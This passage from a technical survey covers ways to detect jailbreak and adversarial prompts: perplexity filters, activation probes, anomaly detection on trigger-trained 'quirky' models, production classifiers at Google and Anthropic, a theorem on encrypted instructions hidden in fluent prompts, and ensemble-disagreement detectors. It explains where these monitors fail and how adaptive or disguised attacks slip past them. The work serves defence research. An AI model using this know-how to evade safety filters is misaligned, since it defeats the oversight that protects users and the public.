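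Checking a prompt in windows also gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. A 400-token prompt contains 40 separate ten-token windows, and one window above the threshold is enough to flag it. If 1 in 1,000 harmless windows exceeded the threshold, independently of each other, the filter would flag about 4% of harmless prompts of that length.

### Perplexity filters in tests

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated about 1,400 attack prompts with Zou's program and scored them with GPT-2, a small open model. Apart from prompts in which the search had not got beyond its starting text, all had a perplexity above 200, and most were above 1,000. But some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts they scored had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. These were typically single words or short phrases, especially ones containing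 code, mathematics, misspellings or a language other than English.

A threshold on perplexity alone would therefore have rejected many harmless prompts. Alon and Kamfonas noticed that the attack prompts were fairly long, since each consisted of a complete request plus a suffix, while many of the harmless prompts with extreme scores were very short. They trained a classifier on just perplexity and length. On the test data, it detected 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

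In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) compared a perplexity filter that scored the whole prompt with one that scored ten-token windows. They set each threshold at the highest value in a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so that the filters would react to the attack string and not to the request. On five chat models, both filters caught practically every attack. However, the whole-prompt filter also flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged an average of 9%, with 16% for one model. Jain and colleagues considered these rates untenable for blocking users, but thought perplexity could help decide which prompts to check further.

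Jain and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers. Up to 32% of the adapted attack strings got past the windowed filter, compared with none of the originals, but the attacks also became less effective at making the model comply. Most image detectors did worse than this, a difference Jain and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of searching through text, where an attacker has to swap whole tokens instead of slightly adjusting pixels. Zou's program already used 100,000 to a million times as much computation as a typical attack on an image classifier. A better search method could remove this advantage, and an attacker who writes fluent prompts does not need to search at all.

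*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) confirmed the pattern for prompt injection, finding that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text and poorly against one that produced readable text. The filter needs almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. Researchers have also moved from scoring windows of text to scoring single tokens, as in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*. Token-level scores could show an analyst exactly which part of a prompt is suspicious, but like the filter, they don't help with an attack written in ordinary prose.

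### Two ways to use activations

A jailbreak with ordinary wording may still produce unusual activations, which are the numbers that each layer of a language model computes for every token. Activations reflect what the text means as well as how it is worded. A defender can use them in two main ways.

An anomaly detector learns only from trusted prompts. The defender runs these through the model, records the activations and summarises their normal range, for example with the averages and covariances used to compute the Mahalanobis distance. The defender needs no examples of attacks, so the detector might catch one that nobody has seen before. However, the trusted prompts have to cover most of what honest users will do, and the detector will miss any attack whose activations fall within the normal range.

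A probe is a small classifier trained on activations from prompts that people or other models have labelled as harmful or harmless. It learns which differences in the activations separate the two groups and can ignore the rest. If someone asks for a bread recipe in Welsh, an anomaly detector fitted on English prompts may well flag the request, while a probe trained to recognise requests about weapons probably won't. But the only attacks in the probe's training data are ones the defender has collected or invented, so the probe may miss a new kind of jailbreak that the anomaly detector would flag.

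### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an ambitious form of anomaly detection called mechanistic anomaly detection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes the aim as noticing when a model departs from its expected patterns, without having to understand all of its reasoning or guess in advance what might trigger the departure. This could reveal a problem even when the answer looks fine. For example, a model might approve a payment because the invoice is correct, or because a hidden phrase in the invoice triggered the approval, and it may have computed the same answer differently in each case.

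Johnston and colleagues, working with the research group EleutherAI, tested the idea on "quirky" models, which they had trained to behave in two ways. The model was supposed to answer correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb if it contained one of 16 other names such as Bob. The names therefore worked roughly like an attacker's secret trigger.

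The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice names. Johnston and colleagues tested them on hard questions with twelve other Alice names and twelve Bob names, so a detector could not succeed by memorising names or questions. An earlier version of the data used only one Alice name and one Bob name, which made the anomalies easier to detect on most tasks.

The table gives the average AUROC of all the detectors tested. A dash means the model had not properly learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was little to detect.

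| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | — |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | — |
| Science questions | 0.52 | — |
| Whether a review is positive | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic, but on some other tasks they were no better than guessing. The results on the population task are particularly discouraging because the same methods worked on one model and failed on the other, although both had learned the quirk. An operator could not have predicted this without labelled examples of the anomaly, and the main attraction of these methods is that they don't require such examples.

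One result does support Christiano's idea. On Mistral, a detector that compared activations with their nearest trusted neighbours had an AUROC of 0.84 on questions where Alice and Bob would agree and 0.81 where they would disagree, so it must have picked up something other than wrong answers. A score measuring how much the answers changed when the question was rephrased had an AUROC of 0.51, close to chance.

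Some of the detectors also used the unlabelled test prompts in training. The best of these averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Operators always have unlabelled traffic they could use in the same way, but the results may not hold there, because anomalies were common in the test prompts and would be rare in most real traffic.

Running several detectors at once would not have helped much. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC had a correlation of 0.97 with the nearest-neighbour detector's and 0.99 with that of a third activation-based detector, so the three mostly succeeded and failed in the same places. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with the activation-based detectors did not improve the results. Johnston and colleagues concluded that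 the methods might be useful when little is at stake, but need to improve before anyone relies on them for more.

### Google's probes for prompts

For their public services, AI companies have relied more on detectors trained on labelled attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use only the activations that the prompt produces in one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because a criminal and a defender may ask almost the same question about a security flaw.

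The simplest probe multiplies the activations $\phi_j(x)$ of each token by a list of learned weights $w$ and averages the results:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} w^{\top}\phi_j(x).$$

Like the perplexity of a whole prompt, this average hardly changes when a short harmful request is added to a long text. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so an attacker can put a 50-token request next to a huge codebase. In tests on such long prompts, the averaging probe missed 99% of attacks.

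Kramár and colleagues mostly solved this problem with overlapping windows. Their preferred probe computes a weighted average of the token scores in every ten-token window and keeps the highest average. It missed only 3% of the long attacks, even though they had trained it only on short prompts. Training on long ones would have cost 22 times as much. Probes that kept the highest single-token score caught even more attacks, but one of them also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

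The next table compares the two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which received the prompt along with instructions to judge whether it was harmful.

| Test prompts | Averaging probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts, flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long ordinary prompts, flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
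| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks, missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation, missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-teaming, missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The windowed probe is nearly as good as the language model overall and needs less than a ten-thousandth of the compute, because Gemini has already computed the activations to answer the prompt. It is weaker on conversations that turn harmful gradually and on attacks that another model has rewritten, as shown in the last row. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

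They got the best results by combining the two detectors. They used the probe for the clear cases and sent the 8% with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This produced fewer errors than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues also report a combination that made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost.

### Anthropic's classifiers for whole exchanges

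Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also checks the answers. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to judge the prompt and another to judge the answer. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that some attacks got past this system because the prompt and the answer each looked harmless on its own. They replaced the pair with a single classifier that judges the answer in the context of the prompt while the model is still writing. The forbidden content in their tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

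The new classifier was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so they looked for ways to use it less often. Their solution was a probe that uses activations from every layer and averages its scores over 16 tokens, to prevent one odd token from setting off an alarm:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\big(w^{\top}\phi_{t-k}(x) + b\big).$$

Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole conversation, while the probe must score every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson and only one moves on to nerve gas. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give the lesson a 50% probability of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the error at each token in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$. A passage with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the probe can score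 the lesson as harmless with almost no penalty. The same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a text classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two text classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. This fits the results from the quirky models, where detectors using the same kind of evidence failed together.

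They compared four systems by cost, by how much real traffic each would refuse, and by how well each withstood red-teamers, people who try to break a system on its owner's behalf. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative cost | Real traffic refused | Red-team attempts | Serious vulnerabilities |
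|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 28% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The fall in cost is large and convincing. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, while the system ran in the background without blocking anyone. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% originally reported for the first system, but their own figure for that design is 0.073%, so the improvement may be much smaller than it sounds. The two intermediate systems had even lower refusal rates.

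A refusal rate on real traffic also differs from a false-positive rate, because some of the refused requests may be attacks. But if 100 in 10 million requests were hostile, as in the earlier example, at most 2% of the refusals would be correct.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. If the final system were as vulnerable per attempt as the one with two classifiers, red-teamers would find 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. Even if it were as vulnerable as the oldest design, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding an attack that worked on all eight questions. Nobody in the same programme found one for the two-classifier system either, but experts outside it later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

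### A theorem about prompt filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no efficient prompt filter can work. For any program that can write a great many different harmless prompts, there exist a language model and an attack program, as fast as the first, whose prompts make that model produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish the attack prompts from the harmless ones.

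The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that take little time to create but a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The usual candidate starts with a number $n$ that is the product of two large secret primes. To solve the puzzle, one has to start with a number $r$ and square it $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ each time, which gives

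$$r^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do the squarings one after another. The creator, who knows the primes, can take a shortcut. For example, with $n = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$ can calculate $(7-1)\times(11-1) = 60$, divide the exponent $2^{10} = 1024$ by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and then calculate $2^4 = 16$. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find them from $n$.

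In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution to such a puzzle as the key. The attacker then takes a program that writes prompts by choosing randomly between words, and uses the encrypted instruction to determine those choices. Encrypted text looks random to anyone who lacks the key, so the finished prompt looks like a harmless one. The language model in the proof recovers the choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter without enough time for the squarings cannot detect the instruction. Perplexity would not help, because the attacker's prompts are as fluent as the harmless ones.

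The theorem covers only filters that are much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that this is the realistic case, because a filter as powerful as the model would need about as much computation and would raise the question of who checks the filter. They also prove stronger results for models that cooperate with the attacker. For example, if the model and attacker share a secret key, even a filter slower than the model cannot tell the prompts apart, as long as the filter runs in polynomial time, which roughly means it cannot break ordinary encryption.

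The theorem establishes only that an unfilterable model exists, so it does not show that any particular filter is useless. Ball and colleagues built theirs to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. They acknowledge that such behaviour may be contrived, but reply that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real ones, such as a flaw in Ethereum contracts that cost its victims more than $60 million in 2016. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop every attack. But an operator also wants to know what share of the attacks people actually send will be stopped, and the theorem cannot be used to estimate that.

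Disguising a request can also make current models' answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues took two disguises that had hidden harmful content from the older classifiers and applied them to difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. A filter that forces attackers to use such methods may reduce the harm they can do even if it doesn't catch them.

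The theorem also assumes that the filter lacks full access to the model's internals while it is running. A probe uses activations that the model has computed, so it could in principle detect a hidden instruction once the model has decoded it. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety.

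## Disagreement between models, and between altered copies of one input

Comparing several models' answers may expose adversarial inputs. The hypothesis is that models which agree on normal inputs will disagree on adversarial ones, because an attack fitted to one model only partly carries over to the others. Comparing a model's answers to altered copies of one input can also expose an attack, since one that depends on exact pixels or wording may stop working when they change.

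### Why an attack might split the models

To attack an image classifier, an attacker usually follows its gradient. If the loss $J(x)$ measures how wrong the model's answer to an image $x$ is, the gradient $\nabla J(x)$ is the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the loss fastest. Suppose the attacker takes a small step of length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient of model 1. The loss of model 2 then changes by about

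$$\Delta J_2 \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla J_2(x)\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the step harms model 2 as much as a step designed for it. If the cosine is 0.3, the step has 30% of that effect. If it is negative, the step makes model 2 more likely to be right.

Networks trained separately tend to have different gradients. Wei and Liu (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, report that when different models misclassify the same adversarial image, they are therefore not very likely to choose the same wrong label. Even modest differences in training seem to matter. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, found that an attack's effects depended on how long a network had trained, how large its layers were and which software framework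 it used.

Models can disagree even when an attack has fooled all of them. One might label an altered stop sign a speed limit sign and another a yield sign. According to Wei and Liu, attacks that aim for any wrong answer carry over to other models more easily than attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer. The first kind may therefore fool many models into different mistakes, while the second may fool only some of them, and either result leaves some disagreement to detect.

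Comparing models works less well when there are few possible answers. A filter that sorts prompts into harmful and harmless can be wrong in only one way, so two filters that miss the same attack necessarily agree. Image classifiers choose between ten or even a thousand classes, so two that are fooled by the same image can still disagree. The comparison also fails if the models share a weakness, which is known as correlated failure.

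### Disagreement scores

The simplest disagreement score counts votes. If $v_k$ of $N$ models choose answer $k$, the vote entropy is

$$H_{\text{vote}} = -\sum_k \frac{v_k}{N}\ln\frac{v_k}{N},$$

where answers without votes count as 0. It is 0 if all the models choose the same answer, and it reaches its maximum of $\ln N$ if they all choose different ones. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Three models that split two to one score 0.64 nats, and three models with three different answers score 1.10.

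Vote entropy ignores how confident the models are. The Jensen–Shannon divergence takes this into account by using the probabilities $p_i$ that each model $i$ gives to the possible answers. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions:

$$\text{JSD} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

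Suppose three models classify a picture as a speed limit sign or a stop sign, and they predict (0.9, 0.1), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The average prediction is (0.633, 0.367), which has an entropy of 0.657 nats. Each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats. The divergence is the difference between these entropies, about 0.33 nats. If all three predictions were identical, the average would equal each of them and the divergence would be 0.

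The subtraction separates disagreement from uncertainty, as the next table shows for four sets of predictions.

| Predictions of the three models | Vote entropy | Entropy of the average | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Two (0.9, 0.1), one (0.1, 0.9) | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Two (0.51, 0.49), one (0.49, 0.51) | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.0002 |
| All (0.55, 0.45) | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

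The last row might be a blurry photo that is equally hard for every model. A detector that used only the entropy of the average would rate it more suspicious than the picture in the second row, on which the models disagree. Vote entropy also fails, because it treats the trivial split in the third row like the serious one in the second.

None of these scores shows which model is right. If the picture in the second row is an altered stop sign, the attack has fooled most of the models, so an operator who accepted the majority's answer would be wrong.

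Chatbots write free text instead of choosing from a list, so a detector needs a rule for which answers count as the same. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) proposes "consortium entropy", which groups the answers of several language models by meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. If four of six answers refuse a request and two comply, the entropy is again 0.64. The method was designed to catch false statements rather than attacks, but the argument for using several models is similar. A single model may give the same false answer every time, while models with different training data and designs are less likely to share the mistake.

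### Ensembles trained to disagree

Ordinary training does not encourage models to react differently to altered inputs. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, added such an incentive. They trained several copies of a network together to minimise a loss with two parts, $J = J_e + \lambda J_a$:

$$J = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\sigma_n^{y}(x) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{n<m}\sigma_n(\tilde x)^{\top}\sigma_m(\tilde x).$$

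Here $\sigma_n(x)$ is the list of probabilities from model $n$, $\sigma_n^y(x)$ is the probability it gives to the correct class $y$, and $\tilde x$ is a copy of the image with random noise added. $J_e$ penalises wrong answers on the clean image, $J_a$ penalises agreement between models on the noisy copy, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Two models that both predict (0.9, 0.1) have an agreement of $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. If one of them changes its prediction to (0.1, 0.9), their agreement falls to 0.18.

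The second part does not depend on whether the models are right. Even if they all recognise a slightly noisy photo of a truck, it still trains them towards different answers. Bagnall and colleagues accepted this because they wanted the models to differ near the boundaries between classes, where attacks operate.

The finished ensemble decides as follows:

1. Each model ranks the classes, giving rank 0 to the most likely class, 1 to the next and so on.
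2. The detector adds up the ranks for each class.
3. The smallest total is the disagreement score. With five models, if three rank "speed limit" first and two rank it second, its total is 2.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector rejects the image. Otherwise the ensemble chooses the class with the highest total probability.

Bagnall and colleagues used ensembles of five models, with a threshold of 2 for MNIST's handwritten digits and 5 for CIFAR-10's small photos. The table shows the share of images the detector flagged. In the first four attacks, the attacker had full access to the ensemble but ignored the agreement test.

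| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| With harmless random noise | 30.4% | 39.2% |
| FGSM attack | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| BIM attack | 99.7% | 48.8% |
| DeepFool attack | 45.0% | 42.6% |
| CW attack | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| CW attack made without knowledge of the defence | 3.4% | 6.4% |

The last row counts against the hypothesis, which predicts that an attack not fitted to the ensemble should make its models disagree. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged only 6.4% of these images, compared with 4.6% of clean images. The attack still lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 81.6% to 48.4%, and the models were often wrong together. Bagnall and colleagues note that this attack changed the images much more than DeepFool did.

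The noise row shows a practical problem with the detector. An alarm on CIFAR-10 would multiply the odds of a CW attack by about 15 (68.1 divided by 4.6) if all harmless images were clean, but by only 1.7 if they were all noisy. A service that receives phone photos taken in poor light might be closer to the noisy case.

When the attacker took the agreement test into account, the detection rate for BIM on CIFAR-10 fell from 48.8% to 27.1%, but the share of images the ensemble classified correctly rose from 8.0% to 26.4%. This suggests an attacker has to give up some success to avoid detection, though detection and correct classification together still gave poor protection.

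### Pushing the gradients apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, worked on the gradients directly. If an attack carries over to another model because their gradients point in similar directions, training should make those directions differ. They added a penalty to the usual loss, called the gradient alignment loss:

$$\text{GAL} = \ln\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\cos(\nabla J_a, \nabla J_b)\big).$$

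The sum covers every pair of models, and the exponential makes the most similar pair count most. For three models, the penalty is 2.0 if every pair has a cosine of 0.9 and 1.1 if all the gradients are at right angles.

The gradients of several models can point only so far apart. If each of $N$ gradients is scaled to length 1, the squared length of their sum is $N$ plus twice the sum of all the pairwise cosines. This can't be negative, so the average cosine can't be lower than $-1/(N-1)$. Two models can have exactly opposite gradients, but with five models the lowest possible average is −0.25. In a large ensemble, the lowest possible average is close to zero, so the gradients can at best be nearly orthogonal on average.

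Kariyappa and Qureshi tested ensembles of five networks against attackers who knew the design and training data but not the finished models. The attackers trained their own ensemble, fitted their attacks to it and tried them on the target. With one type of network on CIFAR-10, diversity training raised accuracy under the most effective attack from 8.6% to 50.0%. When the attackers could make changes three times as large to the image, it raised accuracy only from 3.2% to 11.7%. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.9% to 84.0%.

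Another defence, which adds adversarial images to the training data, did better on its own, with 65.9% accuracy against its most effective small attack. Combining it with diversity training gave 71.3%. Diversity training therefore helps, but it is not the strongest defence against attacks carried over from other models.

These figures measure how often the ensemble's combined answer was right. They don't show how often disagreement would have revealed the attack, because the five models can produce a wrong combined answer whether or not they agree. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggested using their method for detection but left this to later work.

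Wei and Liu instead choose models that already differ. Their system, XEnsemble, starts with a pool of accurate models and measures how often each pair agrees beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Two models that agree on 70% of images when chance would give 50% have a kappa of 0.4. Wei and Liu calculate it on images that the models get wrong and prefer teams with a low average. They also want every member to be about as accurate as the protected model, since they found that teams of weak models defend poorly.

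XEnsemble cleans each input image in at least three ways, for example by smoothing or rotating it, and sends every cleaned copy to at least three models. It flags the input if the predictions do not agree enough. This combines disagreement between models with disagreement between copies, but it needs at least nine predictions per image.

### A teacher and its students

A defender can also create extra models solely to detect attacks through their disagreement with the protected model. *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, adapts a method that factories use to find defective products. The "teacher" is a copy of the classifier. Ten small "student" networks learn to reproduce the teacher's features only on clean images. An attacked image should change the teacher's features in ways the students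 have not learned to reproduce.

With $T(x)$ for the teacher's features, $S_n(x)$ for those of student $n$ and $\bar S(x)$ for the average of the $M$ students, the detector calculates two quantities:

$$e(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}\lVert S_n(x) - T(x)\rVert^2, \qquad v(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}\lVert S_n(x) - \bar S(x)\rVert^2.$$

The first measures how far the students are from the teacher, and the second measures how far the students are from each other. Rojas computes both for each small patch of the image, rescales them so that clean images score around 0, adds them, and averages the sum over the image.

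The two quantities overlap because $e$ already includes the disagreement among the students. In general, $e(x) = \lVert \bar S(x) - T(x)\rVert^2 + v(x)$, where the first term is the squared distance between the students' average and the teacher. For example, if the teacher's value for some feature is 10 and three students give 6, 7 and 8, then the first term is 9, $v$ is 0.67 and $e$ is 9.67. Adding $v$ to $e$ therefore gives the disagreement among the students extra weight. The score can still be high when the students agree perfectly, if they all differ from the teacher.

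Rojas compared the method with the LID and Mahalanobis detectors and with one that uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to tell real images from fakes made by another. The table gives detection rates averaged over all false-positive rates up to 20%, a measure on which guessing would score 10%. The attack changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps.

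| Dataset | Student–teacher | Mahalanobis | LID | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 68% | 6% |
| SVHN | 92% | 78% | 34% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 44% | 84% | 35% | 78% |
| ImageNet | 12% | 77% | 27% | — |

The students did well on digits and house numbers (SVHN) but badly on more varied pictures. On ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photos in 1,000 classes, they were close to guessing, although the attack fooled the classifier every time. They came near the Mahalanobis detector only when pixels could change by up to 64 steps, scoring 89% against its 99%. On SVHN, where the students usually led, the GAN detector beat them by 61% to 53% for changes of up to 4 steps.

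Rojas attributes the difference to what each detector has to learn. Mahalanobis distance and LID only summarise the features that the classifier produces, while the students must learn to compute those features from an image. This is harder when the images vary more, and the students were small networks. Rojas suspects that larger ones would do better but lacked the computing power to test this. Mahalanobis and LID also had the advantage of using attacked images in training, while the students learned from clean images alone.

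Attackers who knew the detector succeeded against it on only about 20% of SVHN images, but succeeded against the three other detectors on nearly all of them. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they had very high success rates against every detector. The SVHN result is encouraging but needs testing with stronger attacks, because Rojas kept the attack short to save computing time.

### Comparing language models' answers

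In June 2026 an anonymous author published a design for detecting hostile prompts in the same way, *Ensemble Model Divergence Analysis for Adversarial Prompt Detection in Generative AI Systems* (2026). It is a technical disclosure, a kind of document that inventors often publish to prevent others from patenting an idea. The system would work in four steps:

1. It sends the user's prompt to several language models that differ in architecture, size, generation and safety training. These can include small "canary" models, presumably because they are easier to fool and so react first.
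2. Each model writes an answer, and the system converts every answer into an embedding.
3. It measures the distance between each pair of embeddings and combines the distances into a divergence score.
4. If the score exceeds a calibrated threshold, it flags the prompt.

The disclosure mentions cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $e_i$ and $e_j$. If the system simply averages the distances, the score is

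$$D(x) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big).$$

Suppose four models receive a jailbreak, any two refusals are 0.1 apart, and a refusal and a harmful answer are 0.8 apart. If all four models refuse, the score, which is the average distance between pairs, is 0.1. If one complies, it rises to $(3\times0.1 + 3\times0.8)/6 = 0.45$. If all four comply with similar answers, it falls back to about 0.1, even though the attack has succeeded on every model. The detector therefore works best against attacks that succeed on some models but not others.

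The abstract of the disclosure reports no measurements, such as a detection rate or false-positive rate. One difficulty with the design is that models with different safety training will disagree about borderline requests, such as questions about drug doses, whoever asks them. Another is that having five models each write a full answer takes roughly five times the computation, depending on their sizes. The disclosure suggests running the comparison alongside the main model to avoid delays, but then the alarm may arrive after the user has the answer. The comparison would be more useful for building a record of users who repeatedly cause high scores, which the disclosure also proposes.

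Some systems tested in 2025 and 2026 use similar parts for different purposes. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) asks several language models whether a prompt is an attack and combines their verdicts. GPT-5.1 paired with GPT-5 mini reached an F1 score of 0.8964. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. A perfect score is 1, and the score depends on the share of attacks in the test.) However, many combinations did worse than their best member, and adding models made this more likely.

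*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) uses small classifiers, each trained on a different collection of attacks. For each prompt, it picks a few at random and combines their scores. This reduces the risk of relying on a classifier that was not trained on the attack in that prompt.

Both systems combine verdicts to get a better one, rather than using disagreement as a warning. If two judges give a prompt attack probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as if both had given 0.5. A disagreement score would be high for the first pair and low for the second. Good results from combined judges are therefore not evidence that comparing free-text answers would detect attacks.

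The first of these papers also notes that a language model can judge the same prompt differently on different runs, even with the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Language models therefore sometimes disagree even without an attack, and a threshold for disagreement has to allow for this.

A high disagreement score can also point to a problem with one of the models. *Propaganda AI* (2025) uses disagreement to audit models instead of prompts. It put 360 prompts to five models six times each, producing 10,800 answers, and grouped the answers by meaning. It flags a case when one model answers consistently but most of the others answer differently. An operator who sees models disagree could run the same check before blaming the user, but repeating every prompt six times would take a lot of compute on a live service.

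### Altered copies of an image

Comparing a model with itself avoids the need for several models. Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi proposed one of the best-known methods, feature squeezing, in 2017. The detector makes simplified copies of an image, for example by reducing the number of colours or by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. It then compares the model's prediction $p(x)$ on the original with its prediction on each simplified copy $q_j(x)$:

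$$s(x) = \max_j \lVert p(x) - p(q_j(x))\rVert_1.$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. Suppose the model gives an altered stop sign probabilities of 0.95 for "speed limit" and 0.05 for "stop", but gives a smoothed copy 0.1 and 0.9. The score is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.7, close to the maximum of 2. Smoothing a genuine speed limit sign should hardly change the prediction.

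Wei and Liu measured how several such alterations affect a classifier on CIFAR-10. The table gives its accuracy on clean images and its average accuracy on images from eleven attacks. A standard image has 256 levels of brightness for each colour, 4-bit colour has 16, and 1-bit colour has two.

| Alteration | Clean images classified correctly | Attacked images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 2.1% |
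| 4-bit colour | 93.1% | 34.5% |
| 1-bit colour | 21.1% | 16.3% |
| Median of 2 × 2 pixels | 89.3% | 71.5% |
| Median of 3 × 3 pixels | 75.0% | 62.6% |

These accuracies give only a lower limit on how many images would be flagged by a detector that flags any change of label. The classifier got 2.1% of attacked images right before 2 × 2 median smoothing and 71.5% after, so the label must have changed on at least 69% of them. Accuracy on clean images fell by 5.5 percentage points, so the label must have changed on at least 5.5% of those. For four-bit colour, the lower limits are 32% for attacked images and 1.7% for clean ones. An alteration has to disrupt the attack without damaging the picture, and 1-bit colour clearly damages it.

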